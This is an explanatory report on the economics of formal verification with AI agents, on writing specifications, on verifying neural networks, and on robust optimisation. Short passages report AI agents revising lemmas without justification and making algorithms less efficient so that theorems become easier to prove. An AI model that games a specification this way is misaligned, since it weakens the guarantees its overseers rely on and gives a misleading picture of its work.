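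Dalal never caught Claude taking shortcuts in its proofs, whereas Spiwack had to watch his agent constantly. Differences between the two tasks may explain this. Succinct's agents worked from a finished paper and had instructions not to change any definition or theorem statement without permission. Spiwack's agent was writing the program and its proofs together, so it often had good reason to revise a lemma, and he had to check for revisions that weren't justified.

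People may also have to audit a lot of text. AlphaProof Code produced about 6.5 million lines of proof for libsignal, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that are part of the trusted base. The proof checker verifies the proofs automatically, but specialists still have to audit the trusted lines. This is a substantial job because the lines are dense formal definitions, and lower token prices will not reduce how many there are.

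### Whether verification still adds to the cost

Hickey makes the boldest economic claim, that AI has turned verification from an overhead into a requirement for productivity. Agents generate code and proofs quickly but make many mistakes, and one person could not review all their work. Because a proof checker rejected every invalid proof, he never had to read proofs and could spend his time on statements and designs.

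Hickey's records support part of this. Over 37 days the agents made 2,087 sets of changes to the mathematics files, and no incorrect proof entered the record. Of the mathematics changes, 43% came during stretches of at least an hour in which Hickey gave no instructions.

He was still busy, working 37 hours and 21 minutes during the metered window, or nearly eight hours a day. This figure is coarse because it counts gaps of up to twenty minutes as work. The first count, 44 hours and 25 minutes, was too high. An audit found that the logs had recorded one agent's typing in the other agents' terminals as human.

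The project produced no reliable figure for the cost of verification. Midway through, Hickey's team of agents measured a verification-cost ratio and circulated it internally. They withdrew it the same day, when a second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52. One of the three runs put the overhead between 10 and 100 times, a range the original claim had ruled out. Hickey published the retraction and told the agents never to quote such a ratio again. The three runs differ too much to establish that the overhead is high, but they also provide no support for the claim that verification has stopped adding cost.

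Hickey is also an unusual user. He was an assistant professor at Caltech, where he helped build a proof system, and he says that his results do not show what other people would achieve. Traytel is also a specialist in proof assistants, but he describes himself as clueless about financial mathematics, so his experience suggests that such a specialist need not know the subject of the theorem.

Hickey's agents verified only part of what they built. In the processor design first submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, the circuits that each store one bit, came from definitions that Lean had checked. The rest came from hardware code that the agents wrote without Lean-checked proofs. The project's overall cost is therefore that of a partly verified system.

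Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. Spiwack found the loop considerably faster than writing both a program and its proof by hand, but thought he would have finished sooner by writing only the program. His guess implies that the loop uses roughly a hundred times as many tokens as an AI writing the program without a proof. Hickey instead compares verification with having somebody review AI-written code before anyone can trust it. By that comparison, verification could well be cheaper, particularly for code that would otherwise need expert review. Hickey's project had no control to test this. A proper test would require two teams to build the same system, one with proofs and one with ordinary tests and review, and to count the cost of the bugs that each let through.

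The case that proofs aid productivity is strongest when developers change code that already has a specification. Repairing proofs by hand was slow for the seL4 team, but Spiwack found that agents were good at updating all the proofs affected by a change. Developers can then try riskier optimisations, because the checker will reject any version that no longer meets the specification.

Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, already uses this approach at scale. Language models write every algorithm in assembly, the low-level code that gives the most control over speed, for six processor families. They then prove in Lean that each version computes the right result and that its running time reveals nothing about secret data. The developers can make the assembly as intricate as they like for speed, because the proof replaces human review, which is very hard for such code.

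Verified code can still be slow if nobody measures its speed. Verified Garbage's developers benchmark every algorithm to catch slowdowns. Spiwack's specifications did not cover efficiency, and his agent would make an algorithm less efficient if that made a theorem easier to prove.

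## Writing and checking the specification

As proofs get cheaper, writing and checking the statement to be proved accounts for more of a guarantee's cost. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an AI-written proof that cost $140 in model fees. Human reviewers focused mainly on its statements and definitions. Specification was a problem long before AI could write proofs. Rozier (2016) called it "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying aerospace and other autonomous systems.

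### From a request to a formal statement

Writing a specification starts with finding out what the user wants. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The answer could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appears twice. Only the user can settle which is right, so nobody can check a specification against an independent standard the way they can check code against a test.

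Asking the user a few well-chosen questions can help. Lahiri and colleagues built TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

The next step is to write the requirement as a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each. Either can be too weak or too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is missing. A postcondition that accepts any matching position is too weak, because the verifier will approve a program that returns the third match. One that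 doesn't allow −1 is too strong, because the verifier will reject a correct program.

Agarwal and colleagues had AI agents write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems and ran each specification against test cases, including inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Specifications from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed for 77.8% of the problems, and those from other leading models passed for 51% to 58%. The models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve with correct code. Another AI, asked to judge the specifications, missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught, so it was not a good substitute for testing.

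### Empty and contradictory specifications

Suppose the request is "sort this list". Let *a* be the input and *r* the output. A first attempt at a postcondition might require only that the output is in order:

- for all positions *i* < *j* in *r*, *r*[*i*] ≤ *r*[*j*]

A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The proof would be valid and very short. Requiring *r* to be as long as *a* doesn't help much, since the program could then return a list of zeros. The missing clause is that the output contains exactly the numbers that went in:

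- for every value *v*, *v* occurs as many times in *r* as in *a*

A specification can also require too much. If the author writes < instead of ≤ in the first clause, no program can meet the specification on the input [2, 2], because one clause forbids repeated numbers and the other requires them. This mistake usually becomes apparent when the proof fails. A contradictory precondition is more dangerous. If it requires a list with more than ten elements and fewer than five, every program meets the specification vacuously, because there is no valid input on which it could fail.

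Lahiri recommends testing whether the specification accepts known correct outputs and rejects altered ones, which doesn't require a finished program. For the input [3, 1, 2], the correct output is [1, 2, 3], and four altered outputs might be [ ], [1, 2], [1, 1, 3] and [3, 1, 2]. The order-only specification rejects only the last, for a score of one in four, while the version with both clauses rejects all four.

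Experts make the same mistake. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". It required every output element to appear in both inputs, but did not require every shared element to appear in the output. An empty list therefore satisfied it, as Lahiri's automated check showed.

### When "verified" means very little

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a verifier's approval can conceal. They separate three ways in which verified code can fall short, which they call failure surfaces:

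- **Surface A, verifier acceptance:** the verifier rejects the proof.
- **Surface B, specification binding:** the verifier accepts the proof, but no postcondition refers to anything defined in the separate specification file.
- **Surface C, specification fidelity:** the postcondition refers to the specification, but the specification does not capture what the user wanted.

The first experiment used a rebuilt version of an existing system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and then translates them into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three sets of programming exercises.

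| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that they were well formed and would terminate, but not that they gave the right answer. The prompt is a likely cause, because its example had no postcondition either. The results therefore show that an acceptance rate can be weak evidence of correctness, but they don't measure how often a model fails when asked for a full specification. A specification that names nothing in the other file is also not necessarily vacuous, because a good postcondition can be written out in full without such a reference.

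The second experiment is more informative about specifications that developers take seriously. Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, which releases a component only if its postcondition refers to the specification. With the same model, VCG produced 1,080 fully verified programs from 2,080 attempts on one set of Rust exercises, and 1,545 from 6,870 attempts on a harder set. Of the verified programs, 11.5% in the first set and 14.8% in the second failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but errors in translation or in the tests could also contribute.

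In the harder set, 1,316 programs passed both the proof and the hidden tests. Only 535 of them, or 41%, also passed a further set of checks on the precondition and postcondition. Many programs therefore passed every test despite having incorrect specifications, and a later version of such a program could contain errors without the verifier detecting them.

### What human review costs and what it misses

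The clearest measurement of human time comes from *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of 161 small programming problems with specifications that people wrote in Lean. Each specification took an average of 25 minutes to write and 15 minutes for a colleague to review, with some taking over an hour. That is about 107 hours for the whole set.

The specifications were much less reliable than this care would suggest. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had three AI agents work through the same problems and report any they thought impossible. The agents found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Forty minutes of work on a short function's specification therefore still left it with about an even chance of being wrong. The audit also suggests that AI agents can check specifications well, at least when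 people confirm what they find.

Using both human review and proof can reduce errors in AI-written specifications, because each can reveal errors that the other misses. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write two versions of each postcondition, one in logical terms and one that a computer could run, and then prove that the two agreed. A team member reviewed 300 problems by hand and found errors in the programs or specifications of 21. In nine of these, the proof had succeeded because both versions contained the same misunderstanding. Proof attempts also revealed two specification errors that the reviewer had missed. In one, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from how a person would read it, so a condition that looked right rejected every output.

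People are also worse at reading formal rules than much of the literature assumes. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people read rules written in a logic for describing events over time, which governed a robot team playing capture the flag, and judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three possible answers. They tended to approve the rules, and when the rules allowed their team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were prone to overconfidence.

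AI has made specifications very cheap to draft. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports that an AI system added specifications to C code at an average of $0.62 and 28 minutes per program. It cites five months of manual work to specify and verify a single parser for security certificates, though that was a much larger task than the average. If review costs $100 an hour, CLEVER's 15 minutes of review would cost $25, about 40 times as much as SpecAgent's average draft. At those prices, development cost depends mainly on how many specifications people have to read and how carefully.

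### When requirements change

Specifications usually change, even within one project. *What's in a Proof?* (2025) recorded how experts spent their time on verification tasks. Those using Verus, a verifier for Rust, wrote most of the specification in the first quarter of the session, but still spent around 10% of each later quarter on it.

Changes to existing software are harder to specify than they may appear. Lahiri points out that a request such as "fix this bug" relies on everything the program already does, so the new specification has to state what should change and what should stay the same. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether AI can repair real software with proofs, includes a repair that adds a single line of code but needed an intricate specification. Researchers tested the specification with twenty alternative programs written to break it. When such a program passes, somebody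 must decide whether the specification is weak or the program is a legitimate alternative.

If AI derives the new specification from the current code, the specification may repeat the code's errors. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement together with a faulty program. The models wrote a well-formed specification consistent with the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. They were more often misled by the faulty code than too lenient.

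### Easy and hard properties

All these examples involve short programs with a definite right answer. Some properties are even easier to specify. "The program never crashes" and "the program never reads outside its own memory" mean the same thing for a file compressor as for a battery controller, so engineers can write them once and reuse them. Anthropic and Theorem relied on this in their no-crash proofs.

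"The system does not harm people" is much harder to specify. The writer has to decide which people count, how far into the future to look, and what would have happened otherwise. If a battery controller saves its charge for the evening peak and a household loses power that afternoon, it may or may not have harmed that household. "The economic effects are acceptable" also requires deciding which people's losses are acceptable in exchange for other people's gains.

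### Whether anyone can specify harm

Robin Young, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm is necessarily incomplete, because what counts as harm depends on context and on values outside the system. On this view, more data or cleverer rules can reduce what a specification leaves out but cannot eliminate it.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a more practical objection. Drones do not come with proofs that they cannot crash or cause harm, nor do DNA synthesis machines come with proofs that nobody can use them to make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money, so their absence suggests that they are not practical. The labour of writing proofs may partly explain their absence, so this argument is somewhat weaker now that proofs take little labour,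 but harm is still just as hard to define.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that a specification does not have to define harm exactly. The system is safe if every outcome the specification permits is harmless, even if the specification also excludes many harmless outcomes. A few limits on measurable quantities may be enough to ensure this, though excluding harmless outcomes reduces performance. Young's own proposal similarly replaces rules about harm with physically enforced safety bounds.

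This reply is strongest for machines that affect the world in a few measurable ways. For the battery, limits on current, voltage and transformer temperature cover most of what can go wrong electrically. A drone's specification could limit its speed and confine it to a fenced area, though somebody would still have to show that it can't hurt anyone there.

A machine can check a DNA synthesis order against a list of known pathogens, but a list cannot be used to determine whether a new sequence is dangerous. The machine's operators could permit only sequences that experts have already approved, but this would turn away much legitimate research.

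Young's objection applies most to general-purpose assistants and to AI systems that trade, negotiate or give advice. These systems act mainly through other people's decisions, and no short list of measurements captures the results. Even the battery controller has this problem once it trades on a market, because it could stay within every electrical limit and still raise the neighbours' bills. Its operator could limit how far its trades may move the price, but someone would first have to decide how large an increase the neighbours should bear.

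## Proving properties of neural networks

A limit on a battery's charging rate is easy to specify, but proving that a neural network stays within it is harder than proving the same for ordinary software. A proof about a program can follow the program's steps, but a network consists of thousands to billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as instructions.

A proof about a network covers every input in a chosen region *X*. If the network has only a few inputs, *X* can include every possible sensor reading, and a single proof before release is enough. For an image classifier, *X* is usually a small neighbourhood of one image, such as all versions in which no colour value changes by more than a small amount ε, so each new image needs its own proof.

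### Bounds on a single unit

Most networks that researchers verify are built from ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose a tiny battery controller has one input *x*, the error in a load reading, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It has one ReLU unit, with output *h*, and its own output *y* adjusts the charging rate:

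- *z* = 2*x* + 1
- *h* = max(0, *z*)
- *y* = *h* − 2*x*

The specification requires *y* to stay between 0 and 3. The method of checking this that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper bounds at each step. Here *z* lies between −1 and 3, so *h* lies between 0 and 3. Since −2*x* lies between −2 and 2, the method bounds *y* between −2 and 5, and the proof fails. The true range of *y* is 1 to 2, so the controller is safe. The upper bound is too high because the method adds the highest value of *h*, which occurs at *x* = 1, to the highest value of −2*x*, which occurs at *x* = −1.

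Such errors multiply from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the example of a layer that outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs. Applying it twice doubles each input. Inputs between −1 and 1 therefore end up between −2 and 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4. After twenty such layers, the bounds would be 1,024 times too wide. The effect is also large in trained networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for some inner units of networks that classify handwritten digits, the final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and about 790 in a six-layer one.

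### Straight lines and branching

A method called CROWN gets tighter bounds by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the original input. It encloses the bent ReLU function between two straight lines. If *z* lies between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, then

λ*z* ≤ max(0, *z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), for any slope λ between 0 and 1.

In the example, the upper line gives *h* ≤ 1.5*x* + 1.5, so *y* ≤ 1.5 − 0.5*x*, which is never more than 2. The lower bound depends on the slope λ. With λ = 0 it is −2, no better than before, but with λ = 1 it is 1, and the proof succeeds. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the best slope for each unit.

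In larger networks, even the best lines usually leave a gap. The verifier can then branch, treating *z* ≥ 0 and *z* < 0 as separate cases. In the first case *h* = *z*, so *y* is exactly 1. In the second *h* = 0, so *y* = −2*x*, which lies between 1 and 2. Neither case needs an approximation. With *n* units that could be on either side of zero, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, but good bounds often settle a whole group of cases at once. This procedure is called branch-and-bound. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, builds the branching conditions into the bounds themselves, which allows it to process thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or when it runs out of time.

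### How hard the problem is in theory

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Researchers showed this in 2017 by translating 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle about true and false values, into questions about networks. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a verifier that always found one quickly could also be used to solve every other problem in the class NP quickly. Such a verifier exists only if P = NP, which is still an open question.

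The argument that exact verification must take exponential time in the worst case no longer holds, because it relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Branch-and-bound can still take exponential time, but that doesn't show that every algorithm must. The refutation also doesn't make today's verifiers faster. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT, and translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can enlarge the problem so much that the gain disappears.

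### What verifiers can do in practice

The best measurements come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. Each tool ran on one rented machine with at most one GPU, and average time limits ranged from about 20 seconds to 20 minutes per problem.

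The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 93.8% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid operation | 4,000–680,000 | 10 minutes on average | 62 | 6 | 1 |
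| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs. When researchers first tried to verify them, some proofs took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within the time limit. Much of this success comes from branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses α-CROWN but never branches, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

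The power-grid problems are even closer to the battery case. The networks predict how to run a grid, and the verifier checks that the predictions never break limits on power flow or voltage by more than a set tolerance. Other problems cover behaviour over time by building a model of the physical system into the network. Several tools solved all 12 problems about whether simple controlled systems stay within safe limits, although these networks had at most about 4,000 parameters. For controllers of this size, verification adds little development cost and no run-time overhead.

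A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change, so few units can switch between zero and positive. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply uncertain quantities together in their attention layers, and straight lines fit products poorly. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose tighter lines for this step in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, it gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the transformer set was poorly suited to catching false proofs because its designers had removed most problems with counterexamples.

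Verifiers are part of the trusted base. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results when they run a network. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean and Rocq already do for software.

Building a verifier now takes less effort. Researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code. Vibecheck came second, solving 92.1% of the problems and giving no wrong answers.

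### The accuracy cost of certified training

Ordinarily trained networks are often impossible to certify because tiny changes to the input can alter their answers. *Certified training* makes proofs easier by penalising a network when its worst-case bounds are poor. The resulting networks tend to be less sensitive to their inputs and are usually less accurate.

Researchers often measure this penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that changing each colour value by up to ε cannot alter the answer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds a third measure, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a strong attack. This share can never be lower than certified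 accuracy. At ε = 2/255, each colour value may move by two steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice.

Ladner and colleagues describe networks with state-of-the-art certified accuracy:

| Network and ε | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide seven-layer, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
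| Seven-layer, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

ResNet, a standard design from 2015, classifies about 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training. Compared with that figure, certified training lowers standard accuracy by about 10 percentage points at 2/255 and 36 points at 8/255, though part of the gap may come from the difference in design. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), methods that directly limit how fast a network's output can change achieve better results than this at 8/255.

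Computing time can be as much of an obstacle as training. The wide network is more accurate than the narrower one on unaltered images but has a lower certified accuracy, largely because the verifier ran out of time more often. If every unresolved image turned out to be safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower network. The time limit was already 1,000 seconds per image. Of 60,000 checks across six networks, 2,994 timed out, and running those one after another would take one machine nearly 35 days.

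Certified accuracy also describes only the test images. A car that needed a proof for each new camera image would have to run the verifier while driving, and even a ten-second check would be too slow at a junction.

These figures measure resistance to a narrow kind of change. The NSF workshop report *Science of Safe AI* points out that in practice images change because of rain, fog or people altering the scene, and that such changes are rarely easy to describe mathematically. This limitation matters less for a battery controller, because a range of sensor errors realistically describes what can go wrong.

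### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* avoids analysing the network at all. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and takes a majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that the vote cannot change if the input moves by less than a distance

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is a lower bound above one half on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance is the ordinary straight-line one, so a large change to one pixel counts the same as small changes to many.

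The number of copies limits how high a *p* one can establish. If all *n* copies get the same label, *p* is at least 0.001^(1/*n*) with 99.9% confidence. That gives *p* ≥ 0.933 and *R* = 1.5σ for 100 copies, and *p* ≥ 0.99993 and *R* = 3.8σ for 100,000. In this example, a thousand times as much computing makes the guaranteed distance only about two and a half times as large.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. In Leike's terms, that is a performance tax of about 10 million per cent on each certified prediction, although the copies can run in parallel. The method works for any network that can feasibly be run that often, whatever its internal design. The guarantee is statistical, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. Stronger noise extends the guaranteed distance but makes inputs harder to recognise,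 which reduces accuracy.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

If researchers understand how a network computes its answers, they may be able to prove things about it with less computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this by trying to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of each of several one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

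The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes very long, since four numbers with 64 possible values each make about 17 million inputs. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the network's mechanism to treat many inputs together, but it must assume the worst case wherever the explanation doesn't exactly match the parameters, so the bound it proves is usually looser. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so proofs can also be used to judge how faithful an explanation is.

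The main obstacle was compounding structureless errors, Gross and colleagues' term for small mismatches with no pattern that a proof could exploit. A proof has to assume that these errors all push in the harmful direction, and over many steps their total can make the bound worthless. Gross and colleagues suggested estimating typical behaviour instead, which would give up the guarantee.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general test of explanations and cites later work on them by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. In related work, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns explanations of small parts of a transformer into claims that an automated solver can check, but only for a finite set of inputs.

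### The distance to frontier language models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of analysis to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the words of a text inside the model and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. For the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, they certified 45 of 50 texts when they considered only the 20 most likely tokens, and 20 of the 50 when they considered the full vocabulary. For a version with 355 million parameters, they analysed only one internal attention step, which took about 45 minutes per text.

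Even these results fall short of full proofs about text. The certificates cover changes only 3–7% as large as the smallest swap of one token for another, so they do not cover replacing a single word. Zhang and colleagues also estimated part of the error by sampling, and doubled that estimate as a safety margin. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, but such a search is a test rather than a proof.

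Memory is one barrier to verifying models as large as GPT-3, which was released in 2020 with about 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory use by 34–39% in wide networks by splitting a network's parameters across two GPUs, but found that during branching the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the parameters.

Even with more memory, specifying the inputs would remain a problem. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every text in the set it is checking. Restricting the set to texts with a simple formal structure would help, but users do not write that way. Some certified classifiers limit how sharply the model can respond to its input, but doing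 this in language models would interfere with the abrupt shifts of attention they rely on. For large models, checking each proposed action is currently far more practical than verifying the network.

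## Acting safely under every plausible world model

A filter needs a world model to check a proposed action, and engineers often have several models that fit the data. They can average the models' predictions or allow only actions that are safe under every model. The stricter rule protects people if an unlikely model turns out to be true, but it also blocks useful actions. The resulting performance loss is called the *price of robustness*.

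Let *V*(*a*) be the value of an action or policy *a*, *h*ₘ(*a*) the probability of harm under model *m*, *h̄*(*a*) the average of these probabilities weighted by each model's plausibility, and *d* the limit on harm. For a set of models *M*,

price of robustness = max{*V*(*a*) : *h̄*(*a*) ≤ *d*} − max{*V*(*a*) : *h*ₘ(*a*) ≤ *d* for every *m* in *M*}.

Some calculations use a single best model in place of the average.

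### The battery under three models

Suppose engineers have three models of the transformer that the battery could overload. The transformer is healthy in model A, is worn in model B, and has a hidden fault in model C. Given the data, the engineers assign the models weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The operator can run the battery at high, medium or low output for a year, and the probability of an overload in that year must not exceed 0.001. The numbers are invented for illustration.

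| Output | Income | Harm under A | Harm under B | Harm under C | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.00077 |
| Medium | 85 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.00013 |
| Low | 60 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.000026 |

Averaging permits high output because the average, 0.00077, is below the limit. If the battery must be safe under both A and B, high output fails and the operator earns 85 from medium output. If it must also be safe under C, medium output fails too and the operator earns only 60. The price of robustness is therefore 15 for A and B, and 40 for all three models.

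Evidence that ruled out C would be worth 25 a year, before subtracting the cost of obtaining it, but ruling out only B would be worth nothing because medium output would still be unsafe under C. The cost of requiring safety under every plausible model therefore depends on the most pessimistic model left in the set, and removing milder ones may not reduce it.

Averaging has a different weakness because the decision depends on a small weight that nobody can estimate precisely. C accounts for about two thirds of the average harm from high output, so raising its weight from 1% to 1.5%, with A's reduced to match, would push the average over the limit. And if C is true, high output has a 5% chance of overloading the transformer, which is fifty times the limit.

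### Many small errors and one large one

Operations researchers have calculated how much robustness worsens solutions to larger problems. The first work on robust optimisation, in the early 1970s, assumed that every uncertain number takes its worst value at once. This assumption was so conservative that few people adopted the method. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed an *uncertainty budget*, Γ. A solution must satisfy its constraint whenever at most Γ of the *n* uncertain numbers take their worst values. Γ can range from zero, which gives no protection, to *n*, which restores the original worst case.

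More than Γ numbers may deviate in practice, so Bertsimas and Sim also bounded the probability that the constraint fails. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, this probability is at most exp(−Γ²/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of uncertain numbers. The budget Γ needed for a given level of protection therefore grows only with the square root of *n*. To keep the bound at 1%, Γ must be about 43 when *n* is 200 (roughly a fifth of the numbers) and about 430 when *n* is 20,000 (roughly a fiftieth).

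They tested the method on an invented problem: choosing from 200 items to get the highest total value within a weight limit, when each item's weight could differ from its estimate by up to 10%. A tighter version of the bound gives these results:

| Budget Γ | Total value | Loss | Chance of exceeding the weight limit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | none | no useful bound |
| 25.5 | 5,531 | 1.1% | 4.2% |
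| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.5% | 0.57% |
| 59.4 | 5,456 | 2.4% | 0.0018% |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | 0 |

Most of the protection requires giving up less than half as much as protecting against the full worst case. This result assumes that errors in the items' weights are independent, so some items will usually be lighter than expected when others are heavier. If the same faulty scale was used for every item, they could all be 10% heavier than expected, and only protecting against the full worst case would be safe.

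In the battery example, a hidden fault in the transformer makes every command more dangerous at once, so there are no independent errors to cancel out. The losses of 1–2% are a fair analogy for a guaranteed-safe system with many small, unrelated measurement errors, but they are too optimistic for one whose designers may have misunderstood how part of the world works.

### Robust decisions in sequence

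The battery's controller chooses an action every few minutes, and each choice affects what the battery can safely do later. A robust Markov decision process models this situation with uncertain transition probabilities. Each state *s* and action *a* has a set *P*(*s*, *a*) of possible distributions over the next state. The best policy is the one with the highest worst-case reward, as if an opponent picked the worst distribution from each set.

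Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to find such a policy efficiently. In ordinary dynamic programming, the value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state. The robust version adds a minimum:

*v*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ min over *p* in *P*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s′*)(*r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*v*(*s′*)) ],

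where *r* is the reward and γ the discount factor. A computer repeats this calculation for every state until the values settle. To calculate the worst-case probability of harm from a given policy instead, engineers can run the same recursion with harm as the only cost.

The extra computing is modest. Nilim and El Ghaoui defined the sets by how well each distribution fits the observed data, and found that robustness multiplies the work by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps and of the accuracy required. If the set is a list of *K* scenarios, the work grows *K*-fold. Both figures assume the ordinary problem is small enough to solve, which rules out systems with too many states to list. For a battery with a few thousand states, nearly all of the penalty for robustness is lost reward.

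### Why independent uncertainty adds caution

The recursion works only if the opponent can choose the worst distribution in each state independently, a property called *rectangularity*. Iyengar describes it as a form of independence assumption and warns that it is not always appropriate.

Suppose every household on the battery's street charges its car once a night, at either 6 p.m. or 11 p.m., and nobody knows how many choose each hour. If all of them charge in the same hour, the probability of an overload in that hour is 0.0008, and it falls in proportion if fewer do. However the households divide, the total probability for the night is at most 0.0008, within a limit of 0.001. But a rectangular model treats the two hours separately, so its worst case has every car charging at both 6 p.m. and 11 p.m. That cannot happen, but it brings the total to nearly 0.0016, and the verifier rejects a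 safe policy.

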